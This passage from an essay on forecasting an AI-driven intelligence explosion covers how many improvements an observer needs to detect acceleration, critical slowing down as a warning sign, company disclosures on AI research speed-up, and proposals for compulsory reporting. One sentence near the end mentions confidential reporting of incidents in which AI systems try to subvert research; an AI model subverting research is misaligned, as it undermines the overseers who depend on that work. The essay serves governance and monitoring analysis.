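These ranges assume that the forecaster knows p exactly. Uncertainty about p matters much more, because the time to the singularity becomes very long when p is only just above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses a spread of values for the returns to research, r, that matches Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision. The chance that r exceeds 1 is then 74 per cent. If it does, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes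 more than ten. For long periods, the chance of a wait longer than the period only halves each time the period doubles. The average time is therefore infinite, even though the singularity is certain whenever r is above 1, so a forecaster should give a median date and a range instead of an average.

### How many improvements it takes to be sure

The same model gives a limit on how early an observer could recognise an explosion. The observer records the waits between improvements, then decides whether their average rate is constant, which gives ordinary exponential growth, or rises by the same percentage with each improvement, which leads to a singularity.

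Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. It equals p − 1 times the logarithm of the factor by which the improvement multiplies A. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements the observer needs is about

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on the acceptable chance of error. For a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction, z is 1.645.

The formula comes from comparing a growing signal with constant noise. A single wait gives very little evidence, because its random variation is as large as its average. After k improvements the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Over n waits the evidence adds up to about ℓ²n³/3. The typical result under each explanation then lies √(ℓ²n³/12) standard deviations from the dividing line between them. Setting this equal to z and solving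 for n gives the formula.

Suppose each improvement raises A by 10 per cent and p − 1 is 0.39. Then ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.037. The formula's two factors are 3.19 and 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements, by which time A has grown about sixteenfold (1.1^29). The formula is approximate, and the exact minimum is 30.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Rise in A by then | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
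|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can be confident that a transition is coming with more than half of the time before it still left. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be confident until improvements are arriving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

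No real observer could do this well from such a record. The observer in the calculation sees every improvement as soon as it happens and knows both the starting rate and the exact size of the acceleration to look for. The acceleration begins at the start of the record, and the observer decides only once. Repeating the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms. An observer who had to estimate the starting rate from the same data would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though nobody has proved this for the model. In the 10 per cent example, that would mean 46 improvements and an 80-fold rise in A. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is always enough, because a small enough acceleration can't be distinguished from none.

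Improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. A company may have to wait much longer to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

However, the limit applies only to someone whose only evidence is the record of waits. A company could also measure how much faster its researchers work with each new model, and might find out sooner.

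Even a correct alarm would show only that progress is accelerating. Ord's warning that returns over a finite period can't settle whether growth is singular applies here too, because the test compares only two explanations. If growth instead followed the A log A law, starting with the same acceleration, the arrival rate would rise 2.1-fold after 30 improvements of 10 per cent, compared with about 3-fold under the power law. The waits are so noisy that an observer could easily mistake one law for the other.

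Ord therefore suggests looking at other evidence, such as whether returns have been rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. He also points out that behaviour near the borderline depends on very small differences, but our measurements of AI capability are rough.

### Critical slowing down

Climate scientists and ecologists look for a different warning sign, which they call *critical slowing down*. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. The system is like a ball in a valley that gets shallower until it is flat at the fold. The shallower the valley, the more slowly the ball rolls back after a push.

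Near the fold the ball's speed is μ + αZ², where μ is negative as long as the valley exists. A small disturbance from the valley floor fades at the rate 2√(−αμ), which falls to zero as μ does. In the worked example of the cubic model, where the valley disappears at a push of about 0.24, the effect looks like this:

| Push F | Time for a small disturbance to halve | Variance of random fluctuations (1 at F = 0) |
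|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.23 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

Random shocks constantly disturb the system, so researchers don't need to disturb it on purpose. As recovery from them slows, the fluctuations get larger and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising *autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive measurements.

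Researchers have found these signals before some abrupt changes but not others. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the ancient climate shifts they examined. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues later added predatory fish to a lake and saw warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no such warning before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice from the last ice age, and concluded that random shocks had probably caused those warmings. A large enough shock can knock the ball over the hilltop while the valley is still deep, without any slowing down beforehand.

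False alarms are a problem too. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that switched state purely by chance, with no fold approaching. When they selected only the runs that switched, the standard warning signals appeared more often than they should have. Historical studies may have the same bias, because researchers choose records in which something dramatic happened.

A more basic difficulty with AI is that its capability is already growing and has no obvious resting state to return to. An analyst could fit a trend and study the deviations from it, but a change in the trend itself would look like one large, lasting deviation. The method also needs many measurements, and there are few leading models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had only 13 for their analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss.

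A growing system can also approach a threshold without slowing down at all. One example is fully automated research with β above λ and computing power growing at a constant rate n. The percentage growth rate g of the technology level then changes as

ġ = g × [λn − (β − λ)g]

As before, g settles at λn/(β − λ), so the threshold is at β = λ. A small disturbance to g fades at the rate λn, which doesn't depend on β. With λ = 0.6 and computing power doubling every year, a disturbance halves in 1.7 years whether β is 0.8 or 0.65, which is much closer to the threshold. The pull back towards steady growth gets weaker near the threshold, but research also moves faster, and the two effects cancel. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would see nothing unusual. In this model, the warning is the growth rate g itself, which is four times as high when β is 0.65 as when it is 0.8.

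### What each model says to measure

| Model | What to watch | Warning sign | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth law | percentage growth rate of the technology level | it keeps rising | short, noisy records |
| Fold | recovery from disturbances | it takes longer | AI may have no resting state |
| Self-amplifying loop | loop gain | it approaches 1 | nobody measures it directly |
| Growth in rounds | generation time | it keeps falling | companies rarely report it |
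| Bottlenecks | share of research tasks that only people can do | it shrinks quickly | the last tasks may be the hardest |

Outsiders can follow growth rates most easily. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on the group's capabilities index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. In October 2024, the length of task that AI can complete also began to grow faster, but by only 40 per cent.

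The size of a break in a trend can depend heavily on where the analyst puts it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own calculations for its models in early 2026. The trend becomes 1.86 times as steep with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep with a break at the next version, Opus 4.6. The second figure is so high because it rests mostly on one jump, to Claude Mythos Preview.

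Growth rates don't reveal the cause of an acceleration either. Burtsev recommends estimating the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research over successive development cycles, rather than relying on the slope of a benchmark. He thinks the most informative sign would be that each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

Seeing a transition coming requires knowing how much AI helps researchers and how much that help speeds up overall progress. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the second estimate. If the gain means that people effectively work that much faster, its author expects about fivefold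 to be enough and thinks the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about eightfold. A fourfold gain is close to the author's fivefold threshold but far below Anthropic's. The staff's figure may also be wrong, and the Redwood author thinks credible measurements inside companies are hard but feasible.

### What companies publish, and what they might have to report

Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies. It has published the share of its research and development that AI completes under high-level supervision. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but cautions that computing power grew over the same period and that people still steer the work. Google says only in general terms that its staff use AI,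 to varying degrees, for almost all coding, technical design and research ideas.

None of these disclosures gives the loop gain or the generation time, and companies choose what to publish. However, METR, an outside evaluator, has published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would supply numbers missing from the models:

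- *Computing's share of research spending.* A rising share could mean that machines are replacing staff, though larger training runs would raise it too.
- *The division of computing power between activities.* Automation should shift it towards running AI systems inside the company.
- *Gains in computing efficiency.* Companies would report how much less computing power they need each year for the same performance, ideally for both training and running models.
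- *Controlled comparisons.* People alone, AI alone and mixed teams would attempt the same research tasks.
- *The number and seniority of researchers.* A fall could indicate automation, and would also leave fewer people able to notice when something goes wrong.

No single measure is reliable, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using several together. A company might cut staff for financial reasons, for example, but that explanation would be less convincing if its computing power for agents surged at the same time. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, and for these they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. They consider this suitable for computing use, spending shares, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research.

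Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making standardised reporting compulsory. They argue that existing rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, either cover internal research too weakly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Companies would tell governments and outside auditors what limits their progress and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. This information would be used to estimate the likelihood of an explosion, and economists need the spending division to calculate r. Companies would also report the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency gains, to help detect the onset of an explosion. Ord would add generation times to the list.

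Governments could go further and require companies to have outsiders evaluate their AI systems before using them internally, or to let outside inspectors work on site, as American nuclear power plants do. Chan and colleagues admit, though, that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. Regulators would have to decide in advance which measure to use, and how much it must accelerate, and for how long, to count as the start of one.

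Annual reports would probably be too infrequent. In the example with 10 per cent improvements, even the ideal observer needs about eleven months of data, and the singularity follows less than six months later. A regulator who received figures once a year might not see the acceleration until it was nearly over.
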